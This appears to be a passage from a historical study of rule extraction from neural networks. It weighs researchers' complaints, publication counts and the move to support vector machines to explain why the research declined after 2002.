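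Their call for a consistent theory is related to these concerns. Researchers had many methods and separate results, but little basis for saying which method suited which network. The hardness theorem by Golea, a co-author of both papers, was one of the few general results available. But the complaint is mainly about disorder in the field, and a field can lack theory even when its programs run quickly.

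In a working paper, *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) argued that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have had after nearly a decade of active research. They blamed several "commonly overlooked issues", but thought that extraction had become more important than ever and could still have a significant impact if researchers addressed them.

Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There* (not the 1997 paper by Tickle and colleagues with the same main title), summarise the argument that most researchers had evaluated their methods by comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy, and had often overlooked scalability and generality. Craven and Shavlik defined scalability to cover both running time and the comprehensibility of the results, and argued that a method would be of little use if it stayed fast but its results became unreadable.

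They suggested two directions for dealing with scalability:

- Methods could let the user trade fidelity for comprehensibility, accepting a less exact description in return for a shorter one.
- "Anytime" methods could let the user interrupt extraction and take the best description found so far.

The researchers thought extraction methods would not become widely accepted if they only worked on networks that were specially trained or belonged to a narrow class. Ideally, the methods would also work on models other than neural networks.

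TREPAN already did much of this, since it works with almost any classifier and lets the user stop at any tree size. Craven and Shavlik openly described how their own work addressed the issues, but their list of what the field needed is close to a list of TREPAN's selling points.

Neither suggestion about scalability would make exact extraction feasible; both assume the user will accept an approximation. By 1999, then, two of the best-known critics of scaling were recommending that the field manage the loss of exactness rather than look for a faster exact search.

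### What users of TREPAN found

Johansson and Niklasson tried TREPAN on networks that predicted how many people would remember a car maker's advertisements, given the maker's spending on television, newspapers and other media. TREPAN handled only classification, so they had to replace the predicted number with a yes-or-no prediction of whether the week's result would exceed the 66th percentile of the training data.

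The extracted trees were more accurate on new data than the trees that See5, the Windows version of C5.0, learned directly, and about as complex. But Johansson and colleagues still considered the extracted trees "rather complicated" for people who had to make decisions with them. Their criticism is useful because they had tried someone else's method on their own problem. They also ran into a limit on generality, but they don't report that TREPAN was too slow.

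They replaced it with G-REX, which uses genetic programming to generate many candidate rules and repeatedly change and recombine the best ones. Candidates score higher if they agree more with the network and are shorter. In one test with four car brands and only 50 test weeks for each, the rules that G-REX extracted from neural networks were right in 85 per cent of test weeks on average, compared with 82 per cent for the networks and 62 per cent for single trees from C5.0.

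Johansson and colleagues also argued that local methods have an inherent scaling problem. They wrote that the size of a rule for a unit with n inputs, each with k possible values, could reach kⁿ. That is the number of input combinations, whereas a single conjunctive rule needs at most n conditions. They were still right that a straightforward search is impossible for large networks. They conceded that G-REX itself needed a lot of computation and that they had not yet tried it on a really large data set.

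### When extraction is worth the trouble

In 2000, Tickle, Andrews, Diederich and two co-authors wrote that research on extracting knowledge from networks had continued "unabated" for almost ten years, and asked what progress it had produced. They listed several open questions, including how to identify the problem domains where extraction would outperform methods such as decision trees.

After ten years of work, it is damaging that nobody can say in advance when extraction is worth doing. Until someone can, most users who don't yet have a network will reasonably run C4.5 on their data instead.

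Löfström and Johansson later reported that many studies found extracted models more accurate than readable models learned directly from the data. The studies they cite include work by Craven and Shavlik, however, and Craven had picked problems that favoured networks.

### Zhou on fidelity and accuracy

Zhou thought researchers had confused two goals. Most wanted rules that were both faithful to the network and accurate about the world, but he argued that this was sometimes impossible. For example, if the network misclassifies a case in a two-class problem, the rules must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity.

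The size of the conflict is easy to calculate. Whenever the rules are right and the network is wrong, the two disagree, so

accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network ≤ 1 − fidelity

If the network is right on 90 of 100 test cases and the rules are right on 94, the two must disagree on at least four cases, so fidelity can't exceed 96 per cent. Rules with perfect fidelity would also be right on 90.

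Zhou raised this because he and two colleagues had published a method that gave either high fidelity with moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings, and they had not said which setting to prefer. He recommended ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate, readable classifier. To understand how a particular network works, he recommended ignoring accuracy instead, because rules that are more accurate than the network misrepresent it.

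Zhou's dilemma between fidelity and accuracy arises only when the extracted rules are more accurate than the network. On all of Craven's classification problems, TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks, so perfect fidelity would have made them more accurate. The dilemma therefore doesn't explain the errors in these trees.

Zhou's distinction matters more for exact extraction, which means perfect fidelity. He considered accurate, readable classifiers the field's principal goal and understanding the network a secondary one. He criticised researchers who looked only at fidelity or claimed to have reached 100 per cent. On his view, people pursuing the principal goal never needed exact extraction and had no reason to stop because of a proof that it is NP-hard. He mentions Golea's theorem in one sentence, as a "salient theoretical discovery", and does not treat it as an obstacle.

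Zhou also accepted that if another learning method is more accurate than a neural network on some problem, people should use that method instead. Under the principal goal, the value of extraction therefore depends on networks remaining more accurate than other methods, which is a separate issue from how hard extraction is.

### Objections of principle and of use

Asim Roy made a more philosophical objection in 2000, which Zhou reports with approval. Connectionism, the tradition behind neural networks, explains thinking by the joint activity of many simple units. Extracting rules involves reading a network's parameters, and Roy argued that traditional connectionism doesn't allow any procedure to do this. He proposed adding controlling mechanisms to the theory to resolve the conflict, and cited neuroscientific evidence about the role of neuromodulators and neurotransmitters.

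This argument gives engineers little reason to give up rule extraction, even if it holds for brains. A program can read an artificial network's weights from a file, and query-based methods such as TREPAN don't need the weights at all.

Yao (2005), in *Knowledge extracted from trained neural networks*, wrote that extracting rules was one way to understand a network, but that what people should do with the rules afterwards "remains a research question".

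In 1996, Craven had suggested some uses for extracted rules. A program could translate them into database queries and apply them to a large body of data. Part of the solution to one task could help with learning a related one. Rules would also let people replace one part of a model and keep the rest. Mitchell and colleagues had chosen rule-based learning for a calendar-management system for this reason, because the patterns it had to learn changed over time. But their program learned its rules directly from data, so the example doesn't show a use for rules extracted from a network.

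### How much the testimony is worth

Several of these researchers were presenting a method that fixed the fault they described. The table separates their criticisms from those in surveys and position papers, and from researchers' criticisms of their own methods.

| Complaint | Made by authors presenting their own method as an improvement | Made by others, or by authors about their own method |
| --- | --- | --- |
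| Slow or unmanageable search | Towell and Shavlik; Craven; Craven and Shavlik; Johansson and colleagues | Thrun, and Johansson and colleagues, about their own methods |
| Long or complicated descriptions | Towell and Shavlik; Craven; Craven and Shavlik; Johansson and colleagues | – |
| Methods too narrow | Craven; Craven and Shavlik | Baron; Tickle and colleagues; Towell and Shavlik about MofN |
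| Little impact or unclear use | Craven and Shavlik | Baron; Yao |
| Unclear theory or goals | – | Tickle and colleagues; Zhou |

Shavlik was offering TREPAN's source code for Unix and Windows by July 2000, so a lack of software was not the obstacle, at least for that method.

The complaint about search time is credible, even though researchers with faster methods have a reason to stress how slow the old ones were. Anyone can check the exponential counts, and Thrun, as well as Johansson and colleagues, admitted that their own methods required a lot of computation. The complaint about length has less support of this kind, and Towell and Shavlik weakened it with their comparison to handcrafted expert systems.

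These researchers are also less independent than their number suggests. Shavlik was Craven's adviser, and Craven thanks Towell for reviewing his papers. Johansson and colleagues took their five criteria from Craven and Shavlik. In the abstract of the thesis *Rule extraction - the key to accurate and comprehensible data mining models*, Johansson says, as Craven did, that no existing algorithm meets all the criteria, and then presents a new one. Tickle and Diederich co-wrote all four surveys from 1995 to 2000, and published their own extraction method, DEDEC, in 1996. Most of the criticism about length and the computation needed for search therefore comes from one group in Wisconsin, and most of the concern about theory and taxonomy comes from Tickle, Diederich and their collaborators.

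These complaints also may not explain why the research faded, because the researchers who made them were still working on rule extraction and did not think it was dying. Zhou called it a "hot topic" as late as 2004. The complaints are good evidence of why extraction methods found few users, but people who had lost interest in the problem had no reason to publish a paper saying why.

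## Publication records and rival explanations of the decline

Publication counts show when rule extraction declined and which conferences and journals the decline affected, and any explanation has to fit those dates.

### Papers by year

The 2023 review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the most useful count. It searched the major databases and earlier surveys and selected 89 papers that present an extraction method. It describes a first method in 1988, many papers in the 1990s, a decline "possibly due to reduced interest in neural networks", and a recent revival.

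Their tables and text identify 88 of the papers. The table below counts these by year and place of publication. The third column counts papers from NIPS and ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences, and from AAAI and IJCAI, the leading conferences on artificial intelligence in general. The last column counts papers with at least one query-based method.

| Years | Papers | At the four conferences | With a query-based method |
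| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988–92 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 1993–97 | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| 1998–2002 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 2003–07 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2008–12 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2013–17 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2018–21 (four years) | 14 | 3 | 7 |

The research declined slowly at first, then sharply after 2002. Researchers published about five papers a year from 1993 to 1996, three or four a year from 1997 to 2002, and only 15 in total over the next ten years.

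These numbers are small, and they depend on which papers the review included. It left out papers on fuzzy rules or recurrent networks and papers that only apply an existing method. Three of the seven earlier surveys it drew on date from 1995 to 1998, so it may have found a larger share of the papers from the 1990s than of later ones.

The list has no papers from 2003, 2005 or 2007, but research did not stop in those years. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from all kinds of opaque models. Its bibliography includes a 2003 paper by Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak on extracting fuzzy rules from networks and a 2007 paper by Saad and Wunsch on explaining networks by inverting them. The count dropped by more than half after 2002, so the decline is probably real, but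 it may have been less steep than the table shows.

Interest in the subject also outlasted the development of new methods. The publisher's page for the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle lists 966 citing works, some of them from 2023 and 2024. This total can't be used to tell when a decline happened, because it combines citations from nearly thirty years.

### Loss of standing at the main conferences

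Nine of the 20 papers from 1991 to 1995 appeared at one of the four conferences, but none of the 49 from 1996 to 2017 did, although NIPS held a workshop on rule extraction in 1996. Extraction papers had therefore stopped appearing at these conferences well before the total number of papers collapsed.

The change affected more than two groups, so a few productive people moving on doesn't fully explain it. Craven and Shavlik wrote three of the nine conference papers, and Mozer co-wrote two. Without any papers by Craven, Shavlik or Mozer, 12 remain from 1991 to 1995, four of which appeared at these conferences. Fu, Blasig and Thrun wrote one each, and Setiono and Liu wrote the fourth.

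Setiono and Liu continued to work on rule extraction after they left the conferences. Following their 1995 IJCAI paper, they published extraction methods in the journals *Computer* and *Neurocomputing*, and Setiono was still publishing them in 2008. Some extraction papers appeared in prominent journals. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* published three of the 18 papers from 1998 to 2002, and *Artificial Intelligence* published one in 2001. A move from conferences to journals can also mean that a subject has matured.

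After 2002 the papers moved further from mainstream machine learning. Several appeared in operations research or applied computing journals, such as the *European Journal of Operational Research* and *Expert Systems with Applications*. By then, researchers were using algorithms modelled on ant colonies and immune systems to search for rules.

The count of zero depends on what the review includes. For example, Ciatto and colleagues cite Saito and Nakano's 1997 IJCAI paper, but it used networks to discover numerical laws rather than if-then rules.

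### The standing of neural networks around 2000

Like rule extraction, neural networks as a whole lost popularity. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) said that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had "fallen out of favor" in the previous five years, which puts the start of the decline at about 1998.

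They also report that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" or "variational methods" were more likely to be. This gave authors a reason to avoid the term "neural networks", but it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced against networks, because the papers that used the term may have been weaker.

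The workshop programmes fit this account, though they are weaker evidence. KDnuggets (2000), a newsletter on data mining, announced a NIPS workshop on kernel-based learning, the family of methods that includes support vector machines. The following year, NIPS (2001) cancelled a workshop on neural networks in safety-related areas, where readable rules would have been especially valuable. However, NIPS cancelled three other workshops that year, and its notice gives no reasons.

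Simard and colleagues blame the decline of neural networks on a perception that training them required "arcane black magic". They had an interest in saying so, because they were presenting a simpler way to train networks. The failure of rule extraction is an unlikely cause of the decline, because the support vector machines that gained ground were just as hard to interpret.

From 1996 onward, the four conferences have no extraction papers. That is about two years before the date Simard and colleagues give for neural networks going out of favour. But the review also has no extraction papers of any kind from 1992, so a two-year difference is weak evidence that extraction lost its standing first.

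### Four explanations and their predictions

Any of four causes could have produced a decline at roughly this time. They lead to different expectations about what researchers did next.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Searching for rules took too long | Polynomial methods revive the research after 1996 |
| Rule lists were too long | Extraction lasts longest on small problems, and researchers adopt more compact rule languages |
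| Neural networks went out of fashion | Researchers carry extraction over to the next popular opaque model, and return to networks when networks return |
| Readable models learned directly from data were good enough | Extraction survives only where networks are clearly more accurate than such models |

### Search cost and the missing revival

The number of papers fell after TREPAN appeared in 1996, even though TREPAN took only polynomial time for each node of its tree. If search time had been the main obstacle, the number should have risen, and many of the new papers should have built on query-based methods. Those methods became common only later: they appear in 5 of the 30 papers up to 1996, 8 of the 36 from 1997 to 2012, and 11 of the 22 from 2016 to 2021.

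(A query-based method need not be fast. Taha and Ghosh's BIO-RE, published in 1999, works from a truth table, which has about a million rows for twenty true-or-false inputs.)

Better hardware didn't bring a revival either. Simard and colleagues estimated that computers in 2003 were about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, faster than those of eight years earlier. With that speedup, an exponential subset search could handle about five more links per unit. A method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of links, as Towell and Shavlik estimated for MofN, could handle about three times as many. The polynomial methods gained far more from the faster computers, but the number of papers still fell sharply in the following years.

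Golea's hardness theorem also dates from 1996. Diederich's *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008) describes it more precisely than Zhou does, reporting that Golea proved that extracting the shortest DNF from a trained feed-forward network is hard in the worst case, and that extracting the best M-of-N rule is hard even for a single-layer network. Golea also showed that Craven and Shavlik's 1994 algorithm does not always run in polynomial time. Another 21 papers appeared by the end of 2002, whereas the number should have dropped soon after 1996 if these results had persuaded researchers to give up.

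All this is evidence against the idea that rule extraction in general declined mainly because the search took too much computation. It applies much less to exact extraction. The polynomial methods gave up exactness, so a researcher who wanted a perfect description of a network was no closer to getting one in 1997 than in 1993.

The test also calls for caution because a fast method that works on any classifier can reduce the number of papers by leaving less to invent. Diederich calls query-based extraction from support vector machines "trivial", particularly when the data have few features. An existing rule learner can learn from the machine's outputs.

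Success is not a convincing explanation for the falling number of papers, because if the problem had been solved, people should have been using the solution. Diederich, Tickle and Geva (2010) wrote in *Quo Vadis?* that two decades of research had produced significant applications, but that data-mining tools generally still did not include extraction from neural networks. They thought a commercial breakthrough might be some time away. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of their 132 methods, and only ten of those came as reusable libraries.

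### Rule length and small problems

Extraction survived longest on small problems, where lists of rules stay short, as would be expected if long lists were the main obstacle. The 2023 review found that most methods were designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers. Diederich found that most studies of support vector machines used benchmark data with few features. Diederich, Tickle and Geva named the lack of larger benchmark data sets as one obstacle to practical extraction.

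This doesn't separate rule length from search time, since exponential searches also finish only on small problems. Researchers might also have used small public data sets even if their methods scaled well, because these make it easy to compare a new method with earlier ones.

The choice of rule language is a better test. M-of-N rules can replace thousands of conjunctive rules, as researchers had known since the early 1990s. Yet Ciatto and colleagues found that the vast majority of methods still produced propositional rules, which combine simple conditions on single features. The literature also pays too little attention to pruning extracted rules, according to the 2023 review, although large networks can produce many redundant ones. Researchers who thought that length was the main problem would presumably have worked harder on compact rule languages and pruning.

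Researchers could also keep rule lists short by accepting a less faithful description of the network. A researcher who stops growing a decision tree at 15 tests never sees the enormous tree that would match the network exactly. Rule length could therefore have influenced what researchers attempted, even if they wrote little about it.

### Carrying extraction over to support vector machines

Support vector machines offer the best test of the fashion explanation, because they were gaining favour while networks were losing it. They are also opaque. A support vector machine compares a new case x with selected training examples s1 to sm, called support vectors, and calculates

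score = c1·K(s1, x) + c2·K(s2, x) + … + cm·K(sm, x) + b

The kernel K measures how similar two cases are, and training determines the coefficients c1 to cm and the constant b. The machine predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The formula has the same form as a network with one hidden unit for each support vector, so a machine with several hundred support vectors is no easier to read than a network with several hundred hidden units. With a linear kernel, however, the formula simplifies to a single weighted sum of the features, like that of a threshold unit.

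Researchers did carry extraction over, and fairly quickly:

- In 2002, Núñez, Angulo and Català used clustering to find regions of the input space that they could translate into rules.
- In 2005, Barakat and Diederich published a method that learns rules from the machine's answers. Fung, Sandilya and Rao presented one for linear machines at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, and Zhang and colleagues presented another method at a conference in the same field.
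- In 2008, Diederich edited a whole book on the subject, which included a further method by Núñez and colleagues.
- In 2009, Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel published a method that uses active learning, in which the program chooses which cases the machine should label.

Some of these people had worked on neural networks before. Diederich had co-written the main surveys of network extraction, and Baesens had published with Setiono on using it to assess credit risk. Diederich writes that much of the motivation carried over from neural networks and that researchers commonly used the same five evaluation criteria.

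We would expect this if researchers still wanted readable rules but had lost interest in neural networks. It is harder to explain if computational limits had convinced them that extraction was hopeless, because the formula above gives no reason to think that support vector machines are easier to describe. Diederich noted that nobody had yet systematically studied the complexity of extracting rules from support vector machines. The known hardness results did not apply directly, because they depended on the structure or training of neural networks.

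A change of fashion seems to have moved only part of the research to support vector machines. The number of network papers in the 2023 review fell by 11 between 1998–2002 and 2003–07, while the list above has only three papers on support vector machines from the later period. The list isn't a systematic count, so the true number is probably higher.

### The old problem with the new model

Support vector machines are most useful for data with very many features, such as text, speech and images. Most extraction studies used small benchmarks instead, so Diederich considered their results "not very meaningful". He tried a harder case, using 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf.

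The machines used up to 6,484 word stems as features. The decision-tree program trained on their outputs could not handle that many efficiently, so Diederich gave it only 200. For a machine that recognised articles by a particular author, the program produced seven rules with 17 conditions in total, and their results differed from the machine's on 2.3 per cent of the program's training cases.

The results were worse for a machine that recognised articles with a particular emotional tone. The program again produced a short list of rules, and all four used the stem "estat", which nearly always came from "real estate" in these articles. None of the rules included a word connected with emotion.

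In cross-validation, the tree program was wrong in 13.3 per cent of cases and missed nearly all the articles that the machine had labelled as having the tone. There were eight such articles among 120, so a program that labelled every article as lacking the tone would have been wrong in 6.7 per cent of cases. Diederich suspected that the machine was partly recognising topics instead of emotions, but he couldn't be sure because the tree program received so few of the features that the machine had used.

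The rules were excellent by the usual measure because they were few and short. Diederich therefore proposed a further criterion, semantic comprehensibility, for whether rules mean anything to the person reading them. He did not define it formally.

The example shows why a new model could not revive extraction. The method ran quickly and produced short lists only because the program ignored most of the features. Extraction again failed to scale on the kind of data that made support vector machines attractive.

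### The return to networks

If a change of fashion caused the decline, research on extraction should have recovered when neural networks became popular again. The 2023 review includes no papers from 2013 to 2015 but 22 from 2016 to 2021, after deep networks had become standard. Extraction also returned to the main conferences, with two papers at AAAI in 2018 and one at ICML in 2019.

Networks had become much larger by then, so exact extraction from a typical network was harder than ever. If computational difficulty controlled the amount of research, the number of papers should have stayed low. But it rose with the popularity of networks, strong evidence that demand for explanations mattered more. The rise is an imperfect measure of demand because machine learning as a whole had also grown enormously, so 22 papers were a smaller share of the field than they would have been in the 1990s.

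### Readable models learned directly from data

The remaining explanation, that decision trees and other rule learners made extraction unnecessary, fits the dates poorly in its simplest form. Quinlan described his method for learning decision trees in 1986 and published C4.5 in 1993, the year with the most extraction papers in the review. Extraction and tree learning flourished together for years, so explaining a decline after 2002 requires showing that trees had become more competitive or that networks had lost an advantage.

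Decision trees do not seem to have caught up with neural networks in accuracy. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, wrote that most research found techniques such as decision trees often less accurate than neural networks. Craven's results with TREPAN fit this, although researchers demonstrating extraction had a reason to choose problems that suited networks. According to *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, extraction is worth the extra computing time if the network is more accurate than a program that learns rules directly, such as RIPPER.

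Users therefore needed to know when this condition holds. Löfström and Johansson tested whether the characteristics of a data set could predict if extraction would produce an accurate model. To their surprise, a few characteristics were enough on the public data sets they tried. They also found that the form of the extracted model mattered greatly. So users could in principle find out in advance whether extraction was worthwhile on their data set. But this result came in 2005, after the number of papers had fallen.

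Neural networks lost an advantage over other opaque models. Simard and colleagues wrote that standard networks performed "about as well as" other classifiers on data without a known spatial structure. On a well-known set of handwritten digits, they quote earlier error rates of 1.6 per cent for an ordinary two-layer network and 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine, both trained with extra, slightly distorted images. Their own convolutional network, which does use the spatial structure, reached 0.4 per cent. The lost advantage is a reason to replace one opaque model with another, but not to stop wanting rules.

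Much the same is true of tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees. They are often more accurate than single trees, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so they compete with neural networks rather than with extracted rules. Ensembles did not make rule extraction unnecessary, since researchers soon began to extract rules from them too. The case studies in Johansson's thesis include boosted decision trees, and Ciatto and colleagues classify tree ensembles as one of the main targets of methods that use a model's internal structure.

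Rule extraction's main competitors are single trees and rule lists, but extraction researchers themselves adapted one of their programs to do the same job. *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality* (König, Johansson and Niklasson, 2008) showed how to use the extraction program G-REX to learn rules directly from data, so users could get readable rules without training a network.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

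The publication record counts most clearly against two simple explanations of the decline. Slow searches alone cannot explain it, because fast methods did not revive the research. The availability of decision trees alone cannot explain it either, because they were available throughout the best years of rule extraction. The record gives more support to the fashion explanation, because researchers moved from networks to other opaque models, namely support vector machines and ensembles, and then back to networks.

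The publication record can't separate the effects of search complexity and rule length, because both limit extraction to small problems. It also can't show how much either contributed to the decline in exact extraction, because the review doesn't sort its papers by whether they aimed for an exact description. Most of the fast methods did not aim for one.

The publication counts also don't separate Zhou's two purposes for extraction, which are to understand a particular network and to obtain an accurate, readable classifier. Demand for the first falls only when fewer people use networks, while people who just want a classifier can switch at any time to C4.5, which learns directly from the data. The first group could therefore have shrunk because networks became less popular, and the second could have left for direct learning.

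The causes probably also strengthened one another. Because extraction scaled badly, researchers mostly demonstrated it on data with few features. Diederich points out that such data has many alternatives to a support vector machine, and that a decision tree sometimes expresses the relationships best. Extraction therefore worked best where people least needed an opaque model, and such a method is easy to drop when the model it explains goes out of favour.

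Lists of published papers don't show whether reviewers at NIPS and ICML turned down extraction papers after 1996 or researchers stopped submitting them. Records of rejected papers would help to settle this. Continued submissions that reviewers rejected would mean the subject had lost its standing, while an end to submissions would mean its own researchers had lost interest or preferred to publish elsewhere.
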